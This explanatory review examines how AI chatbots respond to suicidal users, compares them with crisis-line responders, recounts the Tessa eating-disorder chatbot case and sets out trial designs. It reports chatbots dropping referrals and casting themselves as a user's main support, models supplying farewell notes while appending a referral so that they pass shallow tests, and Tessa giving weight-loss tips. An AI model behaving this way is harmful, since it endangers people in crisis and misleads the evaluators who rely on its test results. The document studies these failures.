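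The chatbots seldom asked why the user was refusing help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get outside help, 2.0% asked what stood in the way. Repeating the phone number doesn't help someone who is afraid of the police or has a relative to look after.

The scripted user never explained a refusal or changed their mind, as a real person might. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps. Someone using the Claude app, for example, might still see its crisis banner after the chatbot stopped mentioning help.

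### Does persistence help or drive people away?

Advocates of persistence argue that a first refusal is normal and should not end efforts to connect the person to help. Suicide prevention courses for the public teach people to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and then connect them to it. Nepal and colleagues find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal. They also found that chatbots that gave up sooner tended to present themselves as the user's support more often (a correlation of −0.80). When one user declined a referral, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That may comfort someone, but it may also confirm their belief that they need nobody else. Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit, argues that when teenagers talk to AI about their mental health, the goal should be a rapid handover to human care, not a longer conversation.

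Critics worry that a person who hears the same recommendation repeatedly will feel dismissed and leave. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, argue that people can feel abandoned when a chatbot withdraws, which can discourage them from seeking help again. They had 43 clinicians and trainees play fictional clients and rate 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. Each client revealed seven risk factors one by one, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The model invited the client to continue talking in 14% of replies. Invitations became less likely as the conversation went on, and by the seventh message they were about 16% as likely as at the start.

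Every new message added a risk factor, so the study cannot separate the effect of mounting risk from that of a longer conversation. A comparison with seven-message chats about something harmless would have helped to separate them. OLMo-2 is also a poor guide to the chatbots most people use now. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies to refusals.

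A chatbot can both recommend help and keep talking, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. GPT-5.6 Luna persisted through an average of 8.17 refusals and offered to continue the conversation in 94.6% of its replies. The two sides still disagree about how often to repeat the recommendation and what to say in between. People at high risk are also divided over whether a chatbot should put crisis resources or conversation first.

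*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Telling a model that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made it engage more, but did not reliably make its replies less risky. A protocol written with clinicians, covering how to acknowledge the post, check on safety and suggest support, reduced both refusals and risky replies. An AI judge rated the replies, and no suicidal person read them. The study supports giving chatbots clinical guidance, but it cannot show how many times they should repeat a referral, and neither side has tested its view on real users.

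### Can AI judges and simulated users be trusted?

Tests of this size depend on AI judges, since clinicians could not read tens of thousands of replies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked the AI judge used in VERA-MH, an open-source test developed at the mental health company Spring Health. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations for five kinds of safe behaviour. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The AI judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

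The judge therefore agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other, but it can still make serious errors. It missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour that most clinicians had rated as potentially very harmful, depending on which AI model acted as judge. When clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The clinicians all worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the criteria, so outside clinicians might agree less.

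Clinicians can also agree on whether a reply meets a checklist item, such as containing a phone number, but disagree on whether it is safe to send to someone who wants to die. The clinicians who checked DistressBench agreed fairly well on whether a reply met each criterion (0.64 on a similar scale). Their ratings of how safe each reply was during a conversation agreed barely more than they would by chance (0.03), and Rein and colleagues discarded those ratings.

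The simulated users are a bigger weakness. Clinicians found VERA-MH's AI-played users mostly realistic as people with mental health problems, but found their writing style only somewhat realistic. The users' openness about suicide matched their instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. A test needs to reliably include people who hide their suicidal thoughts, because they are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise.

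Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, tried to make its simulated users more realistic by using anonymous patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied from real chats. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on the resulting test of more than 50,000 conversations. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the harmful material, so they would pass a test that only checks for a referral.

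### Do the scores predict what happens to people?

No study has shown that a chatbot's score on any of these tests predicts whether its users contact someone, attempt suicide or survive. Rein and colleagues do not claim that their scores track real harm, Bentley and colleagues say it is unknown whether VERA-MH scores do, and Kelly and colleagues call for studies that follow real users.

The study by Stamatis and colleagues, the Slingshot study that Insel describes, comes closest to comparing a test with real use, but it examines only the replies of the chatbot, Ash. Ash failed 0.4% to 11% of the time on published tests about suicide and self-harm, whereas the three missed cases made up 0.015% of the real conversations. The researchers conclude that failures are far more common in tests than in real use.

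The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that tests exaggerate the danger. Every test question concerned suicide or self-harm, whereas only about 800 of the real conversations seemed to. Test replies were checked for unsafe or direct answers, and real conversations for missing crisis resources. The researchers also ran the tests without Ash's separate safety software, which was active in the real conversations. Even a fair comparison would not show what users did after Ash replied.

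A developer has good reason to stop a chatbot from helping with a farewell note even without a study of outcomes. But the difference between scores of 71% and 88% is much harder to interpret, because it depends on many smaller steps whose value to the user nobody has measured.

A chatbot could score higher on a test yet lead fewer people to contact someone for help. Suppose one chatbot recommends outside help to every user in crisis, and 2% of them contact someone because of it. Another spends longer finding out what is stopping users from seeking help and recommends it to only 60% of them, but 10% of those people act on the recommendation. A test that counted referrals would rank the first chatbot higher, even though it would lead 20 out of 1,000 users to contact someone and the second would lead 60.

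## Where chatbots and trained responders differ

Besides writing good replies, trained responders judge how much danger a caller is in, arrange follow-up calls, and send an ambulance if nothing else works. A fair comparison therefore has to assess chatbots and responders on each task separately.

### Ten tasks

In the table, a comparison "holds" if current chatbots can do the task about as well as a responder, or better. It fails "at present" if better software, or a company willing to employ staff, could close the gap. It fails "in principle" if no change to the software could close it.

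| Task | Trained responder | Chatbot | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being reachable | Callers may have to wait | Replies at once | Yes, in the chatbot's favour |
| Listening | Hears a voice or reads messages | Usually reads messages | Yes for the wording; disputed for the feeling that someone cares |
| Asking about suicide | Expected to ask, but does not always | Some products nearly always ask once a user mentions suicide | Yes for users who are open about it; fails at present for those who hide it |
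| Judging danger | Uses a set model and the caller's voice | Usually judges from text alone | Fails at present |
| Making a safety plan | Works it out with the caller | Can go through the same steps | Fails at present, mainly for lack of evidence |
| Reducing access to means | Can stay on the line while the caller acts | Can advise it, though some products rarely do | Fails at present |
| Handing over to someone | Can bring in another service or a relative | Usually shows a number or link | Fails at present |
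| Sending help | Can send emergency services | May alert a contact the user chose earlier | Fails at present |
| Following up | Can ring back | Usually waits for the user to write | Fails at present |
| Answering for mistakes | Can explain a decision to a supervisor, and can lose the role | Cannot bear responsibility, though its company can | Fails in principle |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look, because responders face limits too. For example, a responder on the phone cannot remove anything from the caller's home, but can wait while the caller or a relative does it, as a chatbot could.

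Lack of relevant training seems to be the main obstacle to chatbots judging danger well. For *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (Chiba, Luo and colleagues, 2026), two experts sorted 154 recorded calls to a Chinese hotline into three levels of crisis. A general-purpose model with no training on such calls agreed with the experts 45.5% of the time, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common level. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the hotline's calls reached 80.5%. Without notes on the caller's voice, such as sobbing or trembling, its score fell to 76.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The general-purpose model was weaker than today's best chatbots, which might do better. Because the study used the experts' opinion as the standard, it cannot show whether people or software could tell who would later attempt suicide.

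Safety planning has better evidence than most of these tasks. Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, cite a meta-analysis of 3,536 patients in which those who received safety planning had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour. Good plans contain specific, personal entries, and a chatbot could ask which friend the user would call and what they would say. But patients usually make these plans with a professional, who can notice when an answer is unrealistic, so the meta-analysis result may not apply to plans made with software.

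### Whose replies seem more compassionate

Chatbots' most favourable experimental results are in listening. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people compared replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences. In the third experiment, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies and GPT-4 wrote the others. The 247 raters gave the AI replies an average of 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. Raters who did not know the source preferred the AI reply 74% of the time, and those who did know preferred it 62% of the time.

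The researchers paid adults in the United States and Canada to rate the messages online. They did not recruit these raters for being in crisis, and the messages were written to somebody else. The volunteers normally help people by phone, but here each wrote a single message to someone who could not reply. Ordinary people picked for their compassionate writing scored about as well as the volunteers. The experiment therefore probably measured skill at writing a warm paragraph, which is a small part of crisis work.

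People also tend to rate AI highly when the reply is about their own life. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked 148 adults to describe six situations and choose whether a person or an AI should respond to each. They chose a person 58% of the time. Yet those who later read one reply of each kind found the AI's more empathetic and felt more heard by it, each by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. This comparison was not randomised. Each reply answered a situation for which the participant had chosen that source, so people may have kept their harder problems for a human. The human replies also came from strangers online, so the result does not apply to friends or trained responders.

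People value the same words less when they think AI wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The advantage shrank if they suspected that the person had used AI. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared answers from doctors and ChatGPT. People rated ChatGPT's answers higher for empathy regardless of who they thought had written them, but they also rated any answer higher if they thought it came from a doctor.

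None of these experiments was designed to study people in a suicidal crisis or to measure whether a reply made anyone safer. A chatbot can also reply warmly without acknowledging the danger. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* reports further results from Judd and colleagues' study of OLMo-2. The model nearly always expressed empathy, but when a client's first message mentioned past suicidal thoughts, it acknowledged the risk in only about 27% of cases, compared with 85% for past self-injury.

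### Does someone have to care?

The effect of labels lends some support to an argument that chatbots cannot protect people as another person can. On this view, people in despair are protected by the belief that they matter to somebody. The best evidence that they matter is that another person gives them time and concern, because both are limited. A chatbot replies to everyone and gives up nothing to do so, so its kindness is not evidence that a particular user matters.

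*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) quotes and disputes a version of this argument that the psychologist Anat Perry made in 2023. Perry's *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026) reports experiments in which the effort people saw in a human reply strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that human empathy does more than automated empathy to make people expect future closeness and commitment. Volunteers at Shout, a British text line, raised a similar worry in interviews for *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*. One thought that software could probably copy a responder's warmth, but that texters might sense something disingenuous in it.

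People report relief from chatbots even though they know they are talking to software. But relief may not be enough to protect someone in a suicidal crisis, because they could finish a chat feeling calmer and still believe that nobody would miss them.

A trial of caring letters offers another possible reply. Veterans received cards signed by one of two strangers, and which stranger signed made no difference to their suicide attempts. But both signers were human, so the trial did not test cards that nobody had chosen to send. The cards may also have had no effect on attempts, in which case changing the signer could not have made a difference.

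One weakness of this argument is that a crisis line volunteer answers whoever calls next and will probably never speak to them again, so the volunteer's attention is not evidence that this caller matters more than any other. It may still be evidence that strangers think people in the caller's position are worth an evening of their time. Another weakness is that participants in the experiments by Wenger and colleagues thought more effort had gone into the AI replies than the human ones, though they may have been judging how much work the replies would have taken a person.

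Tagesson and Stenseke object that care can be valuable even if the recipient doesn't recognise it, as a parent's care is to a child. This is true, but a parent's care protects a child largely because the parent acts on it, for example by noticing that something is wrong and calling a doctor. If care protects adults in the same way, a chatbot's lack of feeling matters less than whether it can bring in someone who will act.

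### A listener who is always there

Chatbots have clear advantages over trained responders. Users don't have to queue, and they can write for hours without wearing anyone out. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, points out that people become reluctant to empathise as they tire. It also cites evidence that people disclose more to a virtual agent because they worry less about being judged. Fear of being admitted to hospital against their will keeps some people from telling a professional, and some users value the fact that a chatbot cannot have them admitted. This advantage will shrink if companies alert relatives or staff more often.

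Software does not tire, but its replies can still get worse during a long conversation, as OpenAI has acknowledged.

A crisis call ends with the responder and the caller agreeing on what will happen next, and the caller then has to rely on someone or something else. A chat can continue all night and resume the next day. This may help a person through a long night, but it can also make the chatbot their main support. Inzlicht and colleagues warn that people who get used to tireless empathy may come to find ordinary human sympathy disappointing. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong worries that people who take every problem to AI will not learn to handle problems themselves. Both of these harms are predictions. Relying on a chatbot is also less of a loss for a person who has nobody else than for one who stops calling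 a friend.

Crisis lines train and supervise their responders and give them a protocol for callers at imminent risk. Researchers who listened to calls still found some very poor ones, but supervisors are responsible for looking for them. The person in the conversation may not notice a bad reply. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy* (Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), two psychotherapists each acted out 12 scenarios about suicide or substance use with an avatar that ran on GPT-4o. Neither thought it had given any risky information. Two other psychotherapists rated the replies and found a problem in 7 of the 24 conversations. These raters often disagreed, and all the replies they rated worst concerned alcohol, so the study is only a small illustration of why outside review matters.

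A chatbot's behaviour can also change with each new version, so a test of an old version may not apply to the new one. In every pair of versions that Nepal and colleagues tested, the newer one stopped making referrals sooner. But updates let a company correct a fault for all its users at once, while a crisis line has to retrain its responders, which takes much longer.

### The Tessa case

In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, closed its human helpline and directed people to a chatbot. The helpline had run for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people had used it the year before. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, contacts more than doubled during the pandemic, and many came from suicidal people. The volunteers had no crisis training. They could not respond immediately to 46% of first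 contacts, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days.

Four days after the helpline's staff formally told NEDA they had unionised, they learned they would lose their jobs. NEDA said the decision had nothing to do with the union, and cited demand and legal liability. It told volunteers it would move towards a "fully automated resource" called Tessa.

Researchers had designed Tessa for a different purpose. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a prevention programme for women at risk of an eating disorder. It used only prewritten replies and took users through a course on body image. In a small study, college students who used it became less concerned about their weight and shape than a control group. But even this version made serious errors, such as congratulating a user who gave not eating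 as a goal.

In 2022, Cass, the company that operated the chatbot Tessa, added a feature that could generate new answers. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa was soon giving her tips on losing weight. NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

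The organisations involved disagreed about who was responsible. NEDA said Cass had never told it about the new feature, but Cass's chief executive said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Generative AI could not explain every problem, because NEDA had passed on a complaint about Tessa's advice on "healthy" snacks in October 2022. Cass said this advice came from the prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead Tessa's design, denied that her team had written it.

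CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* describes Tessa as a replacement for the helpline's workers. NEDA later said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa were separate decisions, although its email to volunteers had announced them together. The published examples come mostly from people testing Tessa, so they do not show how many users got similar advice. The favourable study had tested a prewritten course on body image. Tessa had changed by 2023, when NEDA was promoting it while closing a helpline where people had talked about suicide.

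### Helping responders instead of replacing them

AI can also support a human responder who remains in charge of the conversation. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) studied an AI "copilot" for counsellors on a WhatsApp crisis line in India, using interviews with 20 counsellors, a survey of 56 and 27,778 messages that counsellors had edited. Counsellors reported less mental strain and greater efficiency, but worried about losing their skills, relying too much on the tool and sounding inauthentic. Their reports are good evidence about working conditions, but cannot establish whether the people who wrote to them became safer.

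*Human 2.0?*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which AI suggestions helped people write more empathetic replies to those seeking emotional support. The people who had found empathy hardest improved most. But the benefit could shrink if recipients know AI helped. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people found advice labelled as coming from a human and AI together less empathic than advice labelled as human, and no more empathic than advice labelled as AI. A crisis line could avoid this by hiding the tool, but Inzlicht and colleagues consider it dishonest to use empathic AI without telling people.

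Training avoids this problem because responders practise on a simulated person, then talk to real callers without AI help. Louie and Yang (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with simulated clients, either with or without AI feedback. Those who got feedback became better at asking questions and reflecting back what clients said. Those who only practised did not improve, and their empathy declined. They kept focusing on solving the client's problem, so practice without feedback may reinforce bad habits.

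The evidence on suicide-specific training is weaker. Nobile and colleagues had 20 nurses and nursing assistants spend 20 minutes making a safety plan with a simulated patient. Their willingness to manage actively suicidal patients rose from 6.7 to 7.8 out of 10. *A step toward the future?* found that people learning to ask about suicide and refer someone to help also felt more confident after using a simulator. Confidence may lead people to ask a question they would otherwise have avoided, but it does not show that they ask it well. The ASIST trial found that training responders can change how callers feel by the end of a call, but no similar trial has yet shown this for AI-based training.

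Of the ways to combine chatbots with trained responders, a warm handover would most directly address what chatbots cannot do alone. The chatbot would stay in the conversation until a responder joined, and pass on whatever the user agreed to share so that they didn't have to start again. No published trial seems to have compared this with showing a phone number. Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that referrals from search engines do little to get people to use helplines, which is a reason to try a handover. But people at high risk disagree about whether they want an immediate connection to a human, so users would need to be able to refuse without losing the chat.

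Crisis lines would need enough staff to take the users chatbots hand over. By OpenAI's 2025 estimate, about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them accepted a handover, responders worldwide would have 12,000 more conversations a week. Without more responders, some of those users would leave a chatbot that answers immediately and wait in a queue.

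## How a protective effect could be measured

To measure whether a chatbot behaviour is protective, such as asking what stands in the way of seeking help, researchers estimate how much access to it changes the share of people who attempt suicide in the following year, compared with giving the same people a specified alternative. A trial does this by randomly assigning people to one or the other and comparing the share who attempt suicide in each group.

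### Compared with what?

The same chatbot can look protective or harmful depending on what it is compared with. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 in 1,000 people attempt suicide within a year when they have access to a new version of a chatbot.

| Alternative | Attempts per 1,000 with the alternative | Effect of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Older version of the chatbot | 80 | 10 fewer |
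| No chatbot | 77 | 7 fewer |
| A link to a crisis line and nothing else | 74 | 4 fewer |
| A trained responder | 62 | 8 more |

The company could truthfully say that its update prevents 10 attempts per 1,000 users, even though replacing responders with the chatbot would add 8 per 1,000. If users of the new version made 78 attempts per 1,000, it would still do better than the older version but worse than having no chatbot.

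Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot is the hardest option to arrange, because someone who cannot use ChatGPT can open Gemini. Comparing it with an older version is much easier. One trial, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, randomly assigned 160 adults to use either the rules-based Woebot or a version with generative AI for two weeks, to isolate what the generative AI added. That comparison helps a company decide whether to update its product, but it doesn't help a health service decide whether to offer the product at all. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, plan to review which controls researchers have used so far.

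### A trial that counted attempts

Researchers have already run roughly the right kind of trial, though without a chatbot. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan. Each week, a computer searched the records of US health systems for outpatients who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of recent days. It randomly assigned them to usual care alone or to usual care plus an offer of one of two programmes. In one, care managers checked patients' risk and followed up their treatment. The other taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for overwhelming emotions, through online videos and exercises, with messages from a coach.

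The researchers took self-harm data from health records and deaths from state records, so they did not have to track down participants again. They counted each participant in the assigned group, whether or not that person took up the offer.

*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reported that care management made no clear difference. Over 18 months, 206 of the 6,227 people offered skills training harmed themselves, compared with 162 of the 6,187 in usual care (hazard ratio 1.29, 97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64). The interval only just excludes no effect, and people in touch with a coach might have been more willing to seek treatment after harming themselves, so more of their self-harm may have been recorded. But the estimate for self-harm that led to hospital admission or death was similar, although less certain (1.34, 0.94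 to 1.91).

The skills came from a therapy with good evidence behind it. A before-and-after study would probably have shown improvement, because people entered the trial when their suicidal thoughts were frequent. Only the comparison with usual care revealed the possible harm. A chatbot that teaches the same skills could have the same problem.

### Outcomes from the first hour to the following years

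Distress is the easiest outcome to measure, because a chatbot can ask people to rate it before and after a conversation. Comparing two randomised groups controls for regression to the mean. But people who leave halfway give no second rating, and they may have left because of a bad reply.

Suicidal ideation and intent are closer to what matters. Researchers often measure them with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which separates thoughts from plans and intent. Simon and colleagues used a short online version that rates the past week from 0, for no suicidal thoughts, to 5, for a current and specific plan. A weekly rating gives little information about when a crisis began or ended. Repeated phone prompts can track it over hours, but the answers also alert researchers that someone may be in immediate danger. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide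 Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that responds automatically by encouraging people to use crisis services. In a chatbot trial, both groups would need this protection, which might help them and so make the chatbot's effect harder to detect.

The next outcome to measure is contact with a person or service. A trial on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline shows why researchers should measure contact itself rather than how people feel about it. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) randomised 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance, most often that their problems were not serious enough. Half then got a message addressing that reason, with quotations from a past help-seeker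 and from counsellors, while the others got general advice.

People who got the tailored message were more satisfied and said they were more likely to contact the helpline later. But 33.1% of them clicked the link to it, compared with 35.7% of the others (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). These figures exclude the 37% who quit before the end. Some may have called later, but the site was anonymous, so the researchers could not find out.

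The time people spend with a chatbot is no better than their satisfaction as a measure of whether it protects them. A conversation may last three hours because it is helping, because the crisis is getting worse, or because the user has nobody else to talk to. Someone who leaves after five minutes may have given up or gone to ask a relative for help.

A proximal outcome can stand in for suicide attempts only if changing it changes attempts by a predictable amount. A correlation between the two is not enough. People in less distress may attempt suicide less often, but a chatbot that agreed with a user's reasons for dying could leave them calmer and in more danger. The best support for a substitute would be a series of trials in which larger reductions in an outcome such as intent came with larger reductions in attempts. No such series exists for chatbots. Contact with services is also an uncertain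 substitute, because the veterans in the study by Reger and colleagues apparently used more mental health care after getting caring letters but made no fewer attempts.

Health records are the most practical source of data on suicide attempts, although they miss any that nobody treated. If a chatbot makes people more willing to go to hospital, recorded attempts could also rise even when actual attempts do not. Counting severe self-harm separately reduces this problem, and researchers can use a confidential survey to ask about untreated attempts. Deaths are the clearest outcome but take the longest to measure. According to ISRCTN, the national death records required for the veterans' study become available about two years after the year of death.

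### How many people a trial needs

Attempts and deaths are uncommon, so trials that count them have to be large. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk with the alternative and p₂ is the risk with the chatbot. The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The table starts from the 7.7% of veterans who attempted suicide in the year after contacting a crisis line. Its second row uses the odds ratio of 0.72 that Homan and colleagues found for brief help after an attempt. The yearly suicide rate of 0.3% is an assumption.

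| Effect to detect | Risk with the alternative | Risk with the chatbot | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer people attempting suicide | 7.7% | 6.9% | 18,000 |
| Odds ratio of 0.72 for attempts | 7.7% | 5.7% | 2,400 |
| 20% fewer suicides | 0.3% | 0.24% | 117,000 |

The effect in the middle row is probably larger than a chatbot could achieve, because many people in those trials had several long sessions of therapy. A trial also needs many more people if its participants are at lower risk. If only 1% would attempt suicide in a year, detecting a 10% reduction would require about 148,000 people per group.

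The death rate may be even lower than 0.3%. All 18,644 people in the outreach trial had reported frequent suicidal thoughts, yet fewer than 0.2% a year died by self-harm (45 people in 18 months). At a rate of 0.2%, a trial would need about 176,000 people per group to detect a 20% reduction in suicides.

No chatbot trial so far has been close to these sizes. But if one in 20 of the roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week in OpenAI's estimate agreed to take part, one week would provide 60,000 people, more than enough for two groups of 18,000. Finding out what happened to them would be much harder than recruiting them.

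### Randomising inside a product

The most direct design is for a company to randomise its crisis responses. When a user first shows signs of suicidal risk, the software would randomly assign the account to one of two approaches and keep it there in later conversations. For example, if the user refuses a referral, one approach might repeat it and the other might ask what stands in the way. Assignment has to come before the approaches diverge. One of them may lead people to reveal more about their suicidal thoughts, so the groups would no longer be alike if researchers chose participants based on what they said later.

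This design includes only people whom the software detects, so it cannot measure the effect on users who hide their suicidal thoughts. Some users will also have a second account or use another chatbot, which makes the groups less distinct.

Trials can also recruit through online adverts instead of through the companies. Heinz and colleagues recruited participants for their Therabot trial through adverts on Meta's platforms. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (2023), Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues showed help-seeking adverts to people searching for terms related to suicide. This suggests a way to reach people at a dangerous time, but the trial measured engagement with the campaign, so it cannot show whether anyone became safer.

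### Staggered roll-outs

A company could instead release a new crisis response region by region, in random order. Regions still waiting would serve as the comparison, as untrained crisis centres did in the ASIST trial. Everyone would eventually get the new response, which may make the trial easier to accept.

People in the same region share news, services and seasons, so an extra person from that region adds less information than a person from a new one. In a simple comparison of regions, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per region and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between regions. If ρ is only 0.001, regions of 1,000 people double the required sample, and regions of 10,000 multiply it by 11. Many small regions are therefore better than a few large ones.

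If regions don't receive the chatbot update in random order, researchers have to assume that suicide attempts would have followed parallel trends in every region without it. A similar assumption failed in the study by Reger and colleagues, and this one could fail if the company released the update first in the regions where it was most worried about users.

### Encouraging people to use a chatbot

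Researchers cannot force people to confide in a chatbot or stop them from doing so, but they can randomly invite some of them to try one. The outreach trial worked this way, with randomly chosen patients receiving an offer they could accept or decline.

The weakness of this design is that the measured effect is diluted when the invitation changes few people's use. If a chatbot reduces attempts by 10% among people who use it, but the invitation changes use in only 20% of those invited, the invited group as a whole would have only about 2% fewer attempts. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so an effect one-fifth as large needs about 25 times as many people, or roughly 450,000 per group instead of 18,000. In the outreach trial, 39% of those offered skills training took part, which by the same calculation means a sample between six and seven times as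 large.

Researchers can estimate the effect on people who used the chatbot because of the invitation by dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in chatbot use. This works only if the invitation has no other effect on outcomes. A kind message to someone who has recently been suicidal might have one, since it closely resembles a caring contact. Sending the control group an equally kind message without the chatbot offer would fix this.

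### Comparing a chatbot with crisis-line chat

People who choose a chatbot differ from those who choose a crisis line, so any difference in their later suicide attempts would mostly reflect who chose each service. Randomly assigning suicidal people to a chatbot instead of a responder would allow a fairer comparison but is hard to justify at present. A safer trial could use the queue for a crisis line's chat service. Researchers would randomly assign people to wait as usual or talk to a chatbot while they waited, and everyone would keep their place in the queue. Researchers could then count how many people stayed until a responder joined and track later suicide attempts.

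This would test the chatbot as a supplement to a responder. To show that it could replace one, researchers would have to decide in advance how large an increase in suicide attempts they would accept. A small trial that found no significant difference would not be enough. If 7.7% of people attempted suicide in both groups, ruling out a 10% relative increase, to about 8.5%, would take about 19,000 people per group.

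### Linking chats to health and death records

All these designs require linking users to their later suicide attempts. Users of crisis lines and chatbots are often anonymous, and those who refuse to identify themselves may be at especially high risk. The veterans' study could include only identifiable callers. In the outreach trial, patients' insurers received claims even from outside hospitals, an advantage that chatbot companies lack.

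Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants in their workshop wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive chatbot data and give researchers access to it. Such an organisation could also match chatbot users to health records. The company would send it coded identities and group assignments, health agencies would send it records of suicide attempts and deaths, and researchers would see the results without names or conversations. Users would still have to accept that a record of their crisis existed outside the chat.

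### When the model changes during a trial

A chatbot may go through several versions during a trial with a year of follow-up. Freezing one version would keep the treatment constant, but it could deny participants a safety fix. Researchers could instead test a rule for responding to crises, such as how often to repeat a referral, with both groups using the same underlying model so that they receive any update at the same time. They should record which version each person used and compare only people who joined during the same period.

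Trials can also drop a treatment that no longer looks worthwhile. A British trial for people with serious mental health problems and a recent suicidal crisis began with three treatments, including an app called BrighterSide. According to *Study protocol for an adaptive, multi-arm, multi-stage (MAMS) randomised controlled trial*, the researchers removed the app after results on its effectiveness came out from a separate trial, and kept the other two treatments, structured peer support and safety planning. A chatbot trial could replace outdated versions similarly if its rules for doing so were public from the start.

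### Looking for harm

A trial should be able to detect an increase in suicide attempts as reliably as a decrease. It should also record dangerous replies from the AI, unwanted visits from emergency services, and users who stop mentioning suicide after a bad experience. Fewer crisis messages can mean that people are safer or that they have learned not to mention suicidal thoughts.

Researchers could test whether chatbots displace human contact by asking both groups the same short questions for several months about whom they had seen, whom they had told about their suicidal thoughts, and whether they had cancelled any appointments. Counting how often a chatbot recommends talking to a friend would not answer this question. Health records can show missed therapy, but not that someone has stopped calling their sister.

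Trials should report effects on people at high risk separately. Researchers should choose the subgroups to examine, such as people with an earlier attempt, psychosis or no other support, before anyone sees the data. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of a trial takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall effect, if the difference is as large as that effect. The trial would then need some 72,000 people per group instead of 18,000. A trial that includes only people at high risk may be more practical, partly because they attempt suicide more often, which gives researchers more attempts to count.

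### Ethics and consent

Randomisation is defensible when experts are unsure which option is better, a condition called equipoise. A trial of how often to repeat a referral after a user refuses it would meet this condition, because informed people disagree and products already differ. Hiding crisis-line numbers from half the users would not be defensible on these grounds. To be safe, the control group would keep every existing safeguard, including crisis resources, so the trial could measure only what the new behaviour adds to them.

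Someone at the worst point of a crisis cannot be expected to read a consent form, and asking might drive them away. A company could ask all its users for consent before any crisis, but people who never expect to be suicidal may ignore the request.

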